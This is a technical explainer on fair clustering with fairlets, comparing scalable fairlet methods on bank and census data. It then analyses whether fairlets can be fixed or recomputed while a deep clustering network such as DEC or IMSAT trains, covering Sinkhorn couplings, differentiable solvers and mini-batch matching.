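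S-MPFC, the fastest of the three, first runs ordinary k-means to divide the data into 100 batches and counts each group's members in every batch. It then assigns whole batches to centres with an integer program that adds up these counts. Unlike a fairlet or a coreset point, a batch can have any mix of groups, so finding a valid assignment can be slow when one group is rare. In a dataset of sensor readings from a water treatment plant, only 6% of the readings come from cyberattacks, so few batches contain any. With 10 or 15 clusters and a target close to the maximum, the solver sometimes took a long time to find any valid assignment.

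All three methods are heuristics with no proved approximation factor. But on toy datasets of 21 points, MPFC found the optimal clustering in all six cases where an exact solver could confirm the optimum.

In the larger tests, each method had one hour per task to complete up to 100 runs with different random seeds, and the researchers kept the best result. They used the k-means cost, with 2, 5, 10 or 15 clusters and three levels of required balance. The table shows results for 15 clusters on two datasets. BANK-40K contains 40,004 records of calls to married or single bank customers, and Census 1990 is the sample of 2.46 million people.

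| Dataset and ratio | Ordinary k-means | SFC | MPFC | MS-FlowFC | S-MPFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANK-40K, 415:893 | 678 | 1,488 | 810 | 841 | not run |
| BANK-40K, 208:633 | 678 | 1,147 | 741 | 759 | not run |
| Census 1990, 9:10 | 1,394,466 | 2,027,372 | not run | 1,613,071 | 1,902,220 |
| Census 1990, 1:2 | 1,394,466 | 1,758,309 | not run | 1,435,454 | 1,523,456 |

On BANK-40K with nearly the maximum balance, SFC's clustering cost was more than double that of ordinary clustering, while MPFC's was 19% higher. A single run took 201 seconds with SFC, 452 seconds with MPFC and 4 seconds with MS-FlowFC. SFC's cost varied considerably with the seed, and a single run of MPFC or MS-FlowFC usually gave a lower cost than the best SFC run. With only two clusters, the costs were much closer, at 2,426 for SFC and 2,397 for the other two methods.

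### Was the comparison fair to SFC?

The ratios used in the BANK-40K test put SFC at a disadvantage. Mantuano and colleagues calculated a target balance for each task and gave SFC the closest ratio at or below it, using integers up to 1,000. A full fairlet with ratio 415:893 has 1,308 points, so the dataset could end up as just 31 fairlets, which SFC must group into 15 clusters. In the two-cluster tests, the ratio changed from 67:144 to 335:792 when the target balance fell from 0.47 to 0.42. SFC's objective value rose from 2,426 to 2,536, although a looser balance requirement can't raise the minimum possible value.

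A ratio with much smaller numbers, such as 7:15, would have worked. Its balance is 0.467, slightly stricter than the 0.465 of 415:893 and still below the dataset's own 0.470, and its fairlets have at most 22 points. Anyone using SFC in practice would benefit from looking for a ratio like this one.

The census test avoids the problem, because the researchers chose the ratios 9:10, 3:4 and 1:2 to suit SFC. Even so, MS-FlowFC had a lower clustering cost than SFC in all twelve tasks, by 13% on average and by 18% to 20% with 15 clusters. S-MPFC had a lower clustering cost than SFC in eleven tasks, and by 7% on average over all twelve. It took 2 to 3 seconds per run, compared with 12 to 14 minutes for SFC, an average reduction of 99.7%.

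SFC had two other disadvantages. It completed only four or five runs within the hour, compared with 100 for S-MPFC. The number of runs can't explain the gap between SFC and MS-FlowFC, which completed only five to seven runs with 15 clusters. The benchmark also measured k-means cost but adapted only SFC's clustering step to it, so the fairlets were still designed for k-median. This mismatch may account for part of the gap, but no one has measured how much.

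Some of the loss seems to come from fixing the fairlets in advance. With two clusters, ordinary k-means on the census data already has a balance of 0.93, above every target, so requiring fairness should not raise the k-means objective. MS-FlowFC's objective was within 0.01% of ordinary k-means at every target, but SFC's was 3.7% higher at 9:10 because SFC balances every group of up to 19 people, when only the two final clusters need to be balanced.

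Exact fairlets may lose much less quality than SFC's approximate ones. Schmidt and colleagues built optimal 1:1 fairlets for samples of 1,000 points, used them to find centres, and then solved the fair assignment once. Re-solving the assignment each time the centres moved, as MPFC does, lowered the k-means cost by at most 5% on the diabetes data and hardly at all on the bank and census data. But fairlets do best at balance 1, since their cost made up almost the entire clustering cost on the bank and census data. Repeating the test on the 2.46 million census records would require the 1.5 trillion pairs that SFC was designed to avoid.

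## Why can fairlets not be fixed before a network is trained?

Every fairlet algorithm takes the distances between points as given. That is reasonable for ages and incomes, but for images, text and sensor recordings, distances between the raw data are a poor guide to which items belong together. Xie, Girshick and Farhadi (2015), in *Unsupervised Deep Embedding for Clustering Analysis*, ran k-means on the raw pixels of MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and got a clustering accuracy of only 53%. This accuracy is the share of items that match when each cluster is paired with a different true class in the way that gives the most matches.

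Deep clustering learns better distances from the data. An encoder $f_\theta$, a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$, turns each raw input $x$ into a feature vector $z=f_\theta(x)$. The system then gives each input a soft assignment, meaning a probability for each of the $k$ clusters. Training changes $\theta$ step by step to lower a single loss computed from these assignments, so it learns the features and the clusters together.

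### Two ways to learn features and clusters together

Deep Embedded Clustering (DEC), by Xie and colleagues, uses centres, as k-means does. It first trains an autoencoder, which consists of the encoder and a second network that reconstructs the input from the features. It then discards the second network, runs k-means on the features to get starting centres $\mu_j$, and repeats three steps.

1. Compute the soft assignment of each point $i$ to each cluster $j$ from the distances to the centres:
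$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\lVert z_i-\mu_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{j'}(1+\lVert z_i-\mu_{j'}\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$
2. Compute a sharper target $p_{ij}$. Square each soft assignment, divide it by the soft size of the cluster (the sum of all points' assignments to it), and rescale the results $w_{ij}$ so that each point's targets add up to 1:
$$w_{ij}=\frac{q_{ij}^2}{\sum_{h}q_{hj}},\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{l}w_{il}}$$
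3. Adjust the centres and $\theta$ together to lower the loss $\sum_i\sum_j p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$, which is zero when the assignments equal their targets.

Suppose a point lies at distance 1 from one centre and 2 from another, and the two clusters are equally large. Its soft assignment is 0.71 to the nearer cluster and 0.29 to the other, while its target is 0.86 and 0.14. Training therefore pulls the point's features towards the nearer centre. DEC reached 84.3% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 79.8% when Xie and colleagues froze the encoder after the first phase. On their four datasets, letting the features change during clustering raised accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points.

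IMSAT, from Hu, Miyato and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Discrete Representations via Information Maximizing Self-Augmented Training*, has no centres. Its network works like a classifier and outputs the cluster probabilities $p_\theta(y|x)$ directly. The loss is

$$R(\theta)-\lambda\,\big[H(Y)-H(Y|X)\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $\lambda$ is a weight. $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the average output over all inputs, which is highest when the clusters are equally large. $H(Y|X)$ is the average entropy of the individual outputs, which is lowest when the network is certain about each input. With two clusters, the difference is 0 if every input lands in the same cluster, and also 0 if every input gets a 50:50 assignment. It reaches its maximum, $\log 2$, when the network confidently assigns half the inputs to each cluster.

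The remaining term $R$ penalizes the network for changing its output when an input changes slightly. On MNIST, IMSAT reached 98.4% accuracy. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, it reached 24% with small perturbations alone and 70% when rotations, shifts and changes of scale were added. The method uses distances between data points only to set the size of each perturbation, which is proportional to the input's distance from its tenth-nearest neighbour. Which inputs the network treats as similar depends largely on which changes the designer trains it to ignore.

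Neither method takes account of protected groups. Zhang and Davidson (2021), in *Deep Fair Discriminative Clustering*, ran both on three datasets and measured a balance of 0 every time. MNIST-USPS combines digits from two collections, and the protected group is the collection an image came from. Reverse-MNIST contains 60,000 digits and a copy of each with black and white swapped, so the groups are the originals and the copies. HAR contains motion recordings of 30 people, each of whom counts as a group.

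### Deep clustering in 2025 and 2026

Training the encoder and the clusters together is no longer the default. *CLUBench* (Xiao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 algorithms on 131 datasets, and none of the ten deep methods had a significant average advantage over the best conventional ones, such as k-means and spectral clustering. Most of the datasets were tables, whose columns are already meaningful, so this result is weak evidence about images. However, the study also found that running a conventional algorithm on features from a pretrained network works well for images and text, and takes less effort.

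*VLM4Cluster* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same shift in image clustering. It compares 17 methods on features from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, k-means reached 73.5%, while the best image-only method reached 93.3%. Methods that also use text had the best result in 33 of 45 comparisons.

Joint training continues on a smaller scale. *DiEC* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) starts from a pretrained image generator and adjusts it with a loss like DEC's, and *Joint Representation Learning and Clustering via Gradient-Based Manifold Optimization* (2026) also learns features and clusters together. One reason to train jointly is that, as *Clustering-Friendly Image Representations via Fusion of Global Semantic and Local Relational Embeddings* (2026) points out, CLIP was not trained for clustering, so its features may not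 fit the groups in a particular dataset.

### The argument against fairlets

The first objection to fairlets in deep clustering was that they were slow to compute. In *Towards Fair Deep Clustering With Multi-State Protected Variables*, Wang and Davidson (2019) wrote that the 2017 method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of points and handles only two groups. SFC and anchor matching have since removed most of the speed problem.

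Zhang and Davidson raised a more basic objection, which better algorithms do not remove. Computing good fairlets requires distances, and the relevant distances are those between feature vectors. Those vectors depend on $\theta$, which training has yet to determine. Fairlets "will not work", they write, because the features are "unknown apriori". (The objection doesn't apply to an encoder that has finished training.)

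The argument is a single sentence that does not distinguish between two properties of fairlets, balance and low cost. Only low cost depends on the features.

Balance depends only on how many points from each group are in each cluster, so it doesn't change when the encoder moves the points. Any clustering that keeps every fairlet whole has at least the required balance for every $\theta$. Fairlets drawn at random would give the same guarantee.

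Let $d_\theta(x,y)=\lVert f_\theta(x)-f_\theta(y)\rVert$ be the distance between two inputs after encoding. The triangle inequality holds for $d_\theta$, so the usual two-part bound on the total cost still holds if every distance uses the same $\theta$. But the approximation factor also depends on a limit on the fairlet cost relative to OPT, the cost of the best fair clustering. For 1:1 k-median, that limit holds because the fairlets are a minimum-cost matching. A matching that had the minimum cost before training may be far above the minimum afterwards.

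### Four points and a stretched plane

Suppose two red points lie at $r_1=(0,0)$ and $r_2=(4,1)$, and two blue points at $b_1=(4,0)$ and $b_2=(0,1)$. The matching with the smallest total distance joins $r_1$ to $b_2$ and $r_2$ to $b_1$, each at distance 1. Suppose training then produces an encoder that maps $(u,v)$ to $(0.1u,\,4v)$, because the first coordinate hardly matters and the second matters a lot.

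| Fairlets | Cost on raw data | Cost after encoding | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{r_1,b_2\}$ and $\{r_2,b_1\}$ | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| $\{r_1,b_1\}$ and $\{r_2,b_2\}$ | 8 | 0.8 | 1 |

The first pair of fairlets is better by a factor of 4 on the raw data, but the second is better by a factor of 10 on the encoded data. With two clusters, k-median on the encoded points would choose $\{r_1,b_1\}$ and $\{r_2,b_2\}$ even without a fairness requirement, so requiring fairness would not increase the k-median objective. The old fairlets rule this clustering out and raise the objective from 0.8 to 8. With fairlets recomputed on the encoded data, the best proven approximation factor for this case is about 2.74. If the encoder multiplied the first coordinate by 0.01 instead of 0.1, the old fairlets would give an objective 100 times the minimum, so no fixed approximation factor can hold for them under every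 encoder.

Reverse-MNIST gives a more realistic example, and an extreme one. Let $x$ and $y$ be two original digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The inverted copy of $y$ is $1-y$, and its squared distance from $x$ is

$$\lVert x-(1-y)\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert 1-y\rVert^2-2\,x\cdot 1+2\,x\cdot y.$$

A perfect matching uses every image once, so only the last term differs between matchings. The product $x\cdot y$ measures how much the white strokes of the two digits overlap. On raw pixels, the fairlets that minimize the k-means objective therefore join digits that overlap as little as possible, such as a 1 and a 0 with room for the 1 inside it. Joining each digit to its own inverted copy is ideal for finding the ten digits, but it gives the largest total overlap and therefore the highest k-means objective of any matching.

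### How much the features may change

The old fairlets remain useful if training changes all distances by similar factors. Suppose every distance after training is between $m$ and $M$ times the old one. Let $\mathcal{Y}$ be the fairlets that were cheapest before training and $\mathcal{Z}$ those that are cheapest after it. Then

$$\text{cost}_\theta(\mathcal{Y})\le M\,\text{cost}_{\text{old}}(\mathcal{Y})\le M\,\text{cost}_{\text{old}}(\mathcal{Z})\le \frac{M}{m}\,\text{cost}_\theta(\mathcal{Z}).$$

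The cost of the old fairlets is at most $M/m$ times the minimum. If no distance grows or shrinks by more than 20%, $M/m$ is at most 1.5, and the k-median approximation factor for pairs rises from 2.74 to at most 3.24. If all distances shrink by the same proportion, $M/m$ stays at 1 and the guarantee does not get worse. In the four-point example, $M/m$ is 40.

$M/m$ is unknown before training, and successful training tends to make it large. DEC pulls points towards their cluster's centre, so distances within clusters shrink relative to distances between clusters. If the encoder gives two different inputs the same features, $m$ is 0 and there is no finite bound.

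In DEC, however, the features are partly known, because the encoder has already learned a good deal by the time clustering begins, as the accuracy of 79.8% with frozen features shows. Fairlets computed at that point would be based on much more informative features than pixels. Zhang and Davidson did not measure how much worse these fairlets would get during the clustering phase, because they ran SFC only on fixed autoencoder features.

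The objection is stronger for IMSAT. Its network starts from random weights, so we can infer little about the final features from the early ones. Its loss is also not a sum of distances, so a bound on k-median cost would not limit that loss even if we knew the final features.

### Partners can end up in different clusters

The balance guarantee also requires all members of a fairlet to be in the same cluster. The original method ensures this by assigning every point to the same centre as its fairlet's representative. A network labels each input separately, so it can put members of the same fairlet in different clusters.

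In the four-point example, suppose DEC has centres at $(0.2,0)$ and $(0.2,4)$ in the encoded plane. Each point goes to its nearest centre, which puts $r_1$ with $b_1$ and $r_2$ with $b_2$. This splits both raw fairlets. The balance is still 1, but only because the two splits happen to leave one point of each colour in each cluster.

The two points in a pair will often end up in different clusters. With 100 red-blue pairs and two clusters, 45 pairs might stay whole in each cluster while the other ten are split. If all ten red points from the split pairs go to the first cluster, it has 55 red and 45 blue points, and the balance falls from 1 to 0.82. If the features separate the colours completely, every pair is split and the balance is 0. This is a real risk with digits from two collections, because the collections may differ more in style than a 4 differs from a 9.

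One remedy is to average the soft assignments of a fairlet's members and put every member in the cluster with the highest average. This restores the guarantee for the training data.

### New inputs have no partner

A trained network can label inputs that were not in the training data, which is one of the main reasons to use one. But a fairlet decomposition covers only the points it was computed from, so a new input belongs to no fairlet. The input's sensitive attribute is often missing too, as in Zhang and Davidson's example of a model on a website whose visitors are reluctant to share it.

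If the attributes of new inputs are known, an operator could collect the inputs into batches and build fairlets within each batch. Without the attributes, no method can guarantee balance, because each label depends only on the input. If all the new inputs come from one group, every cluster of them has balance 0.

A network can still carry over some of the balance it learned in training to new inputs. Zhang and Davidson tested this without giving the network the sensitive attribute of the new inputs. Their method trains the network on balanced labels instead of fairlets.

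| Dataset | Balance in training | Balance on new inputs | Highest possible on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-USPS | 0.119 | 0.164 | 0.200 |
| Reverse-MNIST | 0.946 | 0.890 | 1.000 |
| HAR | 0.468 | 0.167 | 1.000 |

On the two digit datasets, the balance of the new inputs was at least 80% of the highest possible value. On HAR, the balance fell to a sixth. Zhang and Davidson suspect that the training and test data have different distributions. The small number of recordings may be another cause. Wang and Davidson had set aside 1,200 HAR recordings for testing, and if the later test set was similar in size, each of the 30 people had on average fewer than seven recordings in each of the six clusters. With so few, a cluster could by chance alone contain 2 recordings from its rarest person and 12 from its most common one, which is a ratio of one sixth.

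### Tying fairlets together with a loss

An obvious response to split partners is to train the network to keep them together. In constrained clustering, a must-link requires two points to share a cluster. A fairlet of $s$ points needs only $s-1$ must-links.

Zhang and Davidson reject constraints of this kind because they apply to individual points, while fairness is a property of whole clusters. The objection is weak because fairlets turn a rule about clusters into links between individual points. Must-links and fairness can conflict in general. *Individual Preference Stability for Clustering* (2022) cites a proof by Davidson and Ravi that it is NP-hard to decide whether any fair clustering satisfies a given set of must-links. But this difficulty disappears when the links come from fairlets, because each linked set is already balanced. *Fairness, Semi-Supervised Learning, and More* (Brubach,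 Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) also proves approximation factors for clustering with must-links when the distances are fixed.

For deep clustering, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Deep Constrained Clustering*, add must-links to DEC through the loss

$$\ell_{ML}=-\sum_{(a,b)}\log\sum_j q_{aj}\,q_{bj},$$

where the first sum runs over the linked pairs. The inner sum is the probability that $a$ and $b$ get the same cluster if we draw each label from its soft assignment. If both points have assignments of 0.9 and 0.1, this probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the second point has the reverse assignment, the probability is 0.18 and the loss is 1.71.

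Putting every input in one cluster trivially minimizes this loss. The problem is worse than usual with fairlets, because a single cluster also has the highest possible balance, so the failure could not be detected by checking the links or the balance. Zhang and colleagues avoid it by also training the network to reconstruct its inputs, which forces the features to stay distinct. IMSAT's reward for equally large clusters would serve the same purpose.

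Computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle. On MNIST, pairwise constraints raised training time from 178 to 197 seconds, and on 604,388 images of house numbers, 120,000 constraints increased it only slightly.

With 6,000 constraints drawn from the true labels, some requiring two images to share a cluster (must-links) and others forbidding it, accuracy on MNIST rose from about 88% to 96%. In tests with some wrong constraints, such as must-links between images of different digits, the whole gain disappeared when the number of wrong constraints reached 20% of the number of correct ones. The network also left most of the wrongly linked images in separate clusters.

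Fairlets fixed in advance could contain far more wrong links. If ten digits are equally common and pairs are chosen without regard to digit, 90% of the links join different digits. With a low weight on the must-link loss, the network would probably break many of these links and lose the balance guarantee. A high weight might preserve the links by training the encoder to place a 1 near a 0. The fairlet cost would then look small in the learned features only because the network had been trained to make it small. The noise experiment is an imperfect guide, though, because it also included wrong constraints that kept similar images apart, and those caused much of the damage.

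No published study appears to have trained a network with fairlets tied together in this way. Zhang and colleagues had the must-link loss and wanted fair clusters, but they proposed a separate loss for fairness, which compares the numbers of men and women in each cluster.

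## Can fairlets be recomputed while the network trains?

Fairlets computed before training get worse as the encoder changes, so one remedy is to recompute them at intervals. Their cost is then at most $M/m$ times the minimum, where $M/m$ depends only on how much distances have changed since the last recomputation. If no distance has changed by more than 5%, $M/m$ is at most 1.11, and the k-median factor for pairs rises from 2.74 to at most 2.85.

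Fairlet algorithms give no useful gradients for the network to learn from, and they need the whole dataset at once, while networks usually train on small batches. Recomputing the fairlets also takes time and changes the training targets while the network is still adapting to the old ones.

### Why the best matching has no useful gradient

The gradient of a loss describes how the loss changes when each weight in $\theta$ changes slightly. In the earlier example, the red points are $r_1=(0,0)$ and $r_2=(4,1)$, and the blue points are $b_1=(4,0)$ and $b_2=(0,1)$. If the encoder multiplies the first coordinate by $w$ and leaves the second unchanged, the distances within the pairs add up to 2 for $\{r_1,b_2\}$ and $\{r_2,b_1\}$, and to $8w$ for $\{r_1,b_1\}$ and $\{r_2,b_2\}$. The first matching is best when $w$ is above 1/4, and the second is best when $w$ is below 1/4. The best matching changes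 only at $w=1/4$, so its derivative is undefined there and zero everywhere else.

The same happens with any matching or flow problem, because each has only finitely many possible solutions. Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers*, stress that the gradient exists almost everywhere. But it equals zero, so it can't be used to learn how to change the features to get different fairlets.

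The total distance between partners in the best matching is much easier to differentiate than the matching itself. In the example, this total is the smaller of 2 and $8w$, which has slope 8 below 1/4 and slope 0 above it. *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers* (Berthet, Blondel and colleagues, 2020) uses the general rule that, for problems of this kind, the gradient of the best value is the best solution. For a matching, the derivative of the total with respect to the distance between two points is 1 if they are partners and 0 if they aren't. A training program can therefore compute the matching, hold it fixed, and differentiate the distances between partners.

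This makes the fairlet cost easy to use as a loss, but it is a poor loss on its own because an encoder can reduce it to zero by mapping every input to the same point. The fairlet cost also doesn't determine the cluster labels. With 100 pairs and two clusters, $2^{100}$ labelings keep every pair together, and all of them have the same fairlet cost. Training would still need a clustering loss, such as DEC's or IMSAT's, and a must-link loss to give both points in a pair the same label.

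All of these losses can be trained without a gradient through the matching algorithm, because the partners can stay fixed between refreshes. Such a gradient is useful only if training should also influence which points the next refresh pairs. For example, $r_1$ and $b_2$ may be closest to each other although the network puts them in different clusters. The encoder could then move the points so that the next refresh pairs $r_1$ with $b_1$ instead. Three techniques provide such a gradient.

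### Sinkhorn: replacing partners with fractions

Optimal transport is the problem of moving one distribution of mass onto another with as little total movement as possible. Its solution is a coupling, a table whose entry $P_{ij}$ is how much mass moves from red point $i$ to blue point $j$. If there are $n$ points of each colour and each has mass $1/n$, some optimal coupling is a perfect matching. The optimal 1:1 fairlets therefore also solve an optimal transport problem, as Kim and colleagues point out.

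A penalty on concentrated couplings removes the jumps. Fatras, Zine and colleagues (2021), in *Minibatch optimal transport distances; analysis and applications*, trace this version to Cuturi (2013). With $C_{ij}$ for the distance between red point $i$ and blue point $j$, the problem becomes

$$\min_P \; \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}C_{ij} + \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\log\big(n^2 P_{ij}\big),$$

where every row and every column of $P$ must add up to $1/n$. The second sum is zero when each red point spreads its mass evenly over all the blue points, and it grows as the coupling concentrates on fewer pairs. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves the problem by setting $K_{ij}=e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}$, starting with every $v_j=1$, and repeating two updates:

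$$u_i \leftarrow \frac{1/n}{\sum_j K_{ij}v_j}, \qquad v_j \leftarrow \frac{1/n}{\sum_i K_{ij}u_i}.$$

The first update corrects the row sums and the second corrects the column sums. Once $u$ and $v$ converge, the coupling is $P_{ij}=u_iK_{ij}v_j$. The updates use only addition, multiplication and division, so standard deep learning software can differentiate through them.

In the four-point example, each red point sends a share

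$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(4w-1)/\varepsilon}}$$

of its mass to the blue point that is nearest on the raw data. At $w=1$ the share is 95% for $\varepsilon=1$ and 73% for $\varepsilon=3$. It now changes smoothly with $w$. But with a small $\varepsilon$ the original problem returns, because the slope at $w=1$ is 0.18 for $\varepsilon=1$ and about $4\cdot10^{-12}$ for $\varepsilon=0.1$.

A large $\varepsilon$, however, weakens the balance guarantee. The rows and columns of a soft coupling have the right sums, so it would still give exact balance if points could be split between clusters. But a person or an image has to go to one cluster, and assigning each point to its most probable cluster can upset the balance. Kim and colleagues measured this using fixed features on census records of 32,561 people, where the best possible balance is 0.494.

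| Method | Balance | Seconds per round |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transport | 0.493 | 5.67 |
| Sinkhorn, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | 0.491 | 5.55 |
| Sinkhorn, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 0.463 | 5.12 |
| Sinkhorn, $\varepsilon=1$ | 0.271 | 4.98 |

The strongest smoothing reduced balance by nearly half and made the computation only 12% faster. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend the exact method, although their algorithm doesn't train an encoder and so doesn't need the gradient.

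Rounding the coupling to whole fairlets restores the guarantee. When the groups are equally large, every coupling is a weighted average of perfect matchings, so at least one of those matchings has a transport cost no higher than the coupling's. Finding that matching takes another exact computation, and the rounded result again changes abruptly as the features change. A training program could use the soft coupling for gradients and the rounded one for labels. With unequal groups, even the exact coupling is usually fractional. If one group has 60,000 images and the other 7,291, each image in the smaller group must receive the mass of about 8.23 images from the larger one. Finding whole fairlets then requires the flow network.

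### Adding noise, or solving twice

Berthet and colleagues keep the exact solver but smooth its output by adding random noise to the costs, solving the problem, and averaging the solutions over $M$ repetitions. If the noise on each of the four distances in the example has a standard deviation of 3, the totals of 2 and 8 change order in about 16% of draws. The average therefore gives each point's nearer partner a weight of about 84% and the other partner about 16%.

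Let $Y(C)$ be the best matching for costs $C$ and $\bar Y(C)$ the average over the noise $\varepsilon Z$, where each entry of $Z$ is standard Gaussian noise. The derivative is

$$\frac{\partial \bar Y}{\partial C}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(C+\varepsilon Z)\,Z^\top\big].$$

This formula measures how the solutions correlate with the noise. If $r_1$ and $b_1$ become partners mainly when the noise reduces their distance, the corresponding derivative is negative.

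The method needs $M$ exact solutions per training step, which can be computed in parallel. In its basic form, it also needs a random number for every possible pair. A single draw can be enough, because gradients computed on random batches are already noisy. Berthet and colleagues used $M=1$ to train a network to find the shortest path across a map, using 10,000 images from a computer game. The average of several matchings is fractional, like a Sinkhorn coupling, but each individual matching is a valid set of fairlets.

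Vlastelica and colleagues need only two exact solutions, and the first one stays intact:

1. Compute the best matching $Y$ for the costs $C$ and use it in the rest of the network.
2. Compute $G$, the derivative of the loss with respect to each entry of $Y$.
3. Solve the matching problem again with the costs $C+\lambda G$, which gives $Y_\lambda$.
4. Use $(Y_\lambda-Y)/\lambda$ as the gradient with respect to the costs.

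Suppose the loss in the four-point example rises by 1 for each of the pairs $\{r_1,b_2\}$ and $\{r_2,b_1\}$. At $w=1$ and $\lambda=4$, each of these pairs contributes 5 instead of 1 to the total in the second computation. Their total is then 10, so the second computation selects the other matching, which has a total of 8. The method returns a gradient of $-1/4$ for the two current pairs and $+1/4$ for the other two, and a training step moves the current partners apart and the alternative partners together. With $\lambda=2$, the current pairs would still have the smaller total, 6, and the gradient would be zero. $\lambda$ therefore has to be large enough to change the solution, and Vlastelica and colleagues used values of about 10 to 20.

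They tested the method on a matching task. Given a grid of handwritten digits, the network had to pair up neighbouring digits so that the two-digit numbers they formed had the lowest possible sum. It found an optimal matching for 92% of new 24-by-24 grids, while a standard image network without a solver never did. *Deep Graph Matching via Blackbox Differentiation of Combinatorial Solvers* (2020) applies the same technique to matching the nodes of graphs.

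These results are only partly relevant to fairlets. The largest grid had 1,104 possible pairs, while Reverse-MNIST has 3.6 billion. The path-finding and grid experiments also had the correct solution for every training example. In clustering nobody knows the correct fairlets, so the loss would have to come from the network's own cluster labels.

A simpler change with much the same purpose is to add a penalty to the distance between points whose current labels differ, so that the solver tends to match points from the same cluster. This works with any exact solver and needs no gradient through it, so the missing gradient is a less serious obstacle than it first appears.

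### Time and memory for each refresh

Reverse-MNIST has 60,000 images in each group, so a table of all 3.6 billion distances between the groups takes about 14 GB in 32-bit numbers at every refresh. Storing a gradient for every distance would take another 14 GB. Fatras and colleagues give the complexity of exact transport as $O(n^3\log n)$. For $n=60{,}000$, the $n^3$ factor alone is $2.2\cdot10^{14}$, which would take 60 hours at a billion steps per second.

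Solvers are usually much faster than this worst case. Based on the relative times Kim and colleagues report, one round with exact transport takes about three minutes for the 32,561 census records and four minutes for 41,108 bank customers. Reverse-MNIST has nine times as many possible pairs as the bank data. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of pairs, a refresh would take 36 minutes, and 50 refreshes would take 30 hours.

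Kim and colleagues reduce the time by splitting the data at random into parts of 1,024 points and matching within each part. For a fixed part size, the time grows in proportion to $n$. A round took 6 seconds on the census data and 7 seconds on the bank data, and at that rate 120,000 images would take about 20 seconds. The whole clustering took 24 minutes on a million artificial points. Larger parts gave similar balance and k-means costs, at least on the three datasets they tried, which had 5, 6 and 66 features. SFC would also be fast enough, but its grids are likely to separate close points when there are hundreds of features.

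Sinkhorn can handle much larger problems without splitting the data. *On Fitting Flow Models with Large Sinkhorn Couplings* (2025) computes couplings of about a million points on 8 or 16 GPUs. It uses them for flow matching, which trains a generative model to move random noise step by step until it becomes data. Pairing each noise point with a suitable data point makes these paths easier to learn. The full table of distances would take 4 terabytes, but the algorithm can recompute distances from the feature vectors as needed. With squared distances, it can use only the products $-x_i\cdot y_j$, because the lengths of the vectors don't affect the optimal coupling. This also made the computation more stable.

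The 60,000 pairs of Reverse-MNIST are well within this range. However, one round of the two Sinkhorn updates takes about 7.2 billion multiplications, and a small $\varepsilon$ requires many rounds. Such hardware can recompute the fairlets after every pass through the data, but doing so for the whole dataset after every training step would be very slow.

### Fairlets inside a mini-batch

Networks usually train on mini-batches, which are small random samples of the data, and update $\theta$ after each one. Computing fairlets separately in each mini-batch would keep them up to date with little computation. Splitting 60,000 pairs into batches with 128 images from each group reduces the worst-case computation for exact matching by a factor of about half a million.

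But a random batch may contain the wrong mix of groups. MNIST-USPS has 60,000 images from MNIST and 7,291 from USPS, a balance of 0.12, so 1:9 is the strictest ratio of the form $1:t'$ that the whole dataset allows. A batch of 256 images contains about 28 from USPS on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Fairlets of ratio 1:9 need at least 26, and about a third of batches have fewer. For Reverse-MNIST, 1:1 fairlets need exactly 128 originals and 128 copies, and only about 5% of random batches have that split.

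Stratified sampling solves this problem by drawing a fixed number of images from each group for every batch. For MNIST-USPS, a batch could contain 228 MNIST images and 28 USPS images. If the fairlets within each batch are balanced, any cluster made of whole fairlets is also balanced, even if they come from different batches.

The cost guarantee does not carry over in the same way, because a point's best partner is usually in another batch. Fatras and colleagues average the couplings from all possible batches and prove that, with suitable sampling, the result is a valid coupling of the full dataset, with a cost at least as high as that of the best coupling. In the extreme case, each batch has one red and one blue point, which must become partners however far apart they are. With such batches, the average distance between partners in the four-point example is 2.5 instead of 1.

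*Recent Advances in Optimal Transport for Machine Learning* (2023), a survey, explains that batch couplings link each point to more partners overall than the full coupling does, because all the mass in a batch must stay within it. The survey also lists unbiased gradients as an advantage of mini-batches, but these gradients are unbiased for the average batch cost, not the full cost. Averaging over more batches of the same size therefore doesn't remove the difference between the two costs, though larger batches reduce it.

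Reverse-MNIST shows how large the error can be. Suppose the encoder already places each digit in a tight cluster far from the others and gives every image the same features as its inverted copy. The best matching of the whole dataset then has a total distance of zero. But 128 random originals and 128 random copies include, on average, only 0.27 images along with their own copies. They also contain different numbers of each digit. If there are 15 threes among the originals and 11 among the copies, four threes must be matched with other digits. With ten equally common digits, about 15% of all pairs are mismatched in this way.

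| Images per batch | MNIST-USPS: random batches that can't form 1:9 fairlets | Reverse-MNIST: pairs with two different digits, equal group sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 33% | 15% |
| 1,024 | 20% | 7.5% |
| 4,096 | 4% | 3.7% |

The 15% figure is close to the level at which wrong must-links and cannot-links cancelled the benefit of correct ones in the constrained clustering experiments on MNIST. But those constraints were fixed throughout training, whereas the wrong pairs in random batches change from batch to batch, so their effects may partly cancel out.

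In *Improving Mini-batch Optimal Transport via Partial Transportation*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) call such pairs misspecified mappings, meaning pairs that are optimal within the batch but wrong for the full dataset. They move only part of the mass in each batch, so that points without a good partner can stay unmatched. They report good results in tasks such as image generation and transferring colours between images. In fair clustering, the unmatched points would belong to no fairlet in that step, and the balance guarantee would not cover them. The method also requires choosing how much mass to leave out.

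Fatras and colleagues instead propose correcting the loss by subtracting the cost that appears even when both batches come from the same group. But this corrects only the total cost, and the batch still contains the wrong partners.

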